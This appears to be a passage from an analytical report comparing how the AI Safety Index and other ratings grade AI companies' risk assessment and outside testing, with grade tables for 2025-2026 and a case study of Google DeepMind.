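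Anthropic led the risk-assessment domain in the second edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), partly because it was the only company to run biology trials with human participants. The institute credited OpenAI with sharing more detail about outside evaluations. Kulp (2025) reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that few letter grades in the third edition, which covered eight companies, were above a C. By July 2026 the institute considered OpenAI the leader in risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its varied outside testers.

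| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Small changes in these grades do not mean much. The experts judge different models in each edition, and a new expert joined the panel in 2026. Elsewhere in the July report, the institute lists OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 as a C+ rather than a C, so OpenAI's apparent fall may be due to rounding.

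The identical risk-assessment grades for the top three also hide a large difference in outside testing. The institute's evidence sheet lists five outside organisations that tested GPT-5.5, but only one, UK AISI, that tested Claude Opus 4.7. One expert criticised Anthropic's "minimal external footprint", while another praised the company's internal tests for autonomy and scheming. Because a single grade covers internal and external testing, good internal tests can make up for a lack of external ones. The grading guide associates a C with "little external input", which describes Anthropic much better than OpenAI.

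The institute acknowledges that companies control most of its evidence. It has to assume that official reports are true, and it often cannot tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds influence their grades and that letting them choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent.

### What rating only the flagship leaves out

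The July 2026 index lists independent review of safety tests as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies, even though METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang had reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss in 2025 and OpenAI had changed the tests in response.

The entry is still correct under the index's rules, because the risk-assessment domain covers only each company's current flagship model, which for OpenAI was GPT-5.5. The gpt-oss review would probably have earned only partial credit anyway. The reviewers had not seen the model's results, so they could not have confirmed that OpenAI reported them accurately, which is half of what the indicator requires.

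Differences in how outside work was classified may explain another part of the gap. Meta said its outside biosecurity advisers helped interpret and validate results for its flagship, Muse Spark. That sounds at least partly like a review, but the institute listed it under outside testing and left Meta's review entry as "Not Mentioned".

The choice of model affects other findings too. The institute criticised the whole industry for running no trials with human participants on the flagships, but its evidence sheet lists two such trials that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6, one version earlier. In one, biologists with PhDs tried to work out the steps for reconstructing a difficult virus. Opus 4.6 also had three named outside testers for alignment. If the index had covered that model, Anthropic would have looked better on both human trials and outside alignment testing.

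The institute does not always apply the rule strictly. It reasonably used Google's Gemini 3 Pro report to judge Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this gave Google credit for work on an earlier model, while Anthropic got no such credit for its trials.

Rating only flagships makes sense because they are usually the most capable models, and a company should not get credit for a thorough test of a model it has since replaced. Counting one model per company also keeps companies with many releases from getting extra credit. But the rating then covers only one release per company, and a company's use of outside testers can change a lot between releases.

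### One company under every rating

Google DeepMind shows how far the verdicts can diverge. The last row gives the coverage marks for two of its models.

| Rating | What it judges | Result for Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Promises in its safety framework | 20%, fifth of 12 |
| STREAM comparison | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Pro | No more than 5 of 19 criteria met for any benchmark, the lowest of three companies |
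| AI Safety Claims | Whether the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro support Google's conclusions | Good hacking tests, but not enough to rule out danger |
| AI Lab Watch | Its whole approach to extreme risks | 21%, second of seven |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Safety practices in six domains | C overall, third of nine; C+ for risk assessment |
| Coverage marks | Who tested each risk domain | Gemini 2.5 Pro: unnamed outsiders in five domains, after release. Gemini 3.1 Pro: unnamed outsiders in four, before release |

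SaferAI and AI Lab Watch differ even more on Meta. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta commits more explicitly in its framework to mapping how a catastrophe could happen and to monitoring models after release, while Google more often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch also counts safety research, where Google DeepMind scored 56% and Meta 28%, and tests the companies have carried out, where Meta scored 1%.

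Both ratings can be right, because Meta wrote firmer promises in some areas and Google DeepMind did more testing and research. Neither rating depends much on who tested Google's models from outside. AI Lab Watch's last update came two months before Google first named its external testers, so giving heavy weight to naming them would not have helped Google.

The STREAM result is harsher because it covers one narrow part of a report in which Google disclosed little, and because it leaves out the red teaming by Google's outside groups. The model therefore did worst on reporting benchmarks even though outsiders had examined it for both chemical and biological risks.

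Readers can learn little from any of these scores about whether an outsider tested Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The index's evidence sheets are more useful than its grades because they list the testers, the domains they tested and the access Google gave them.
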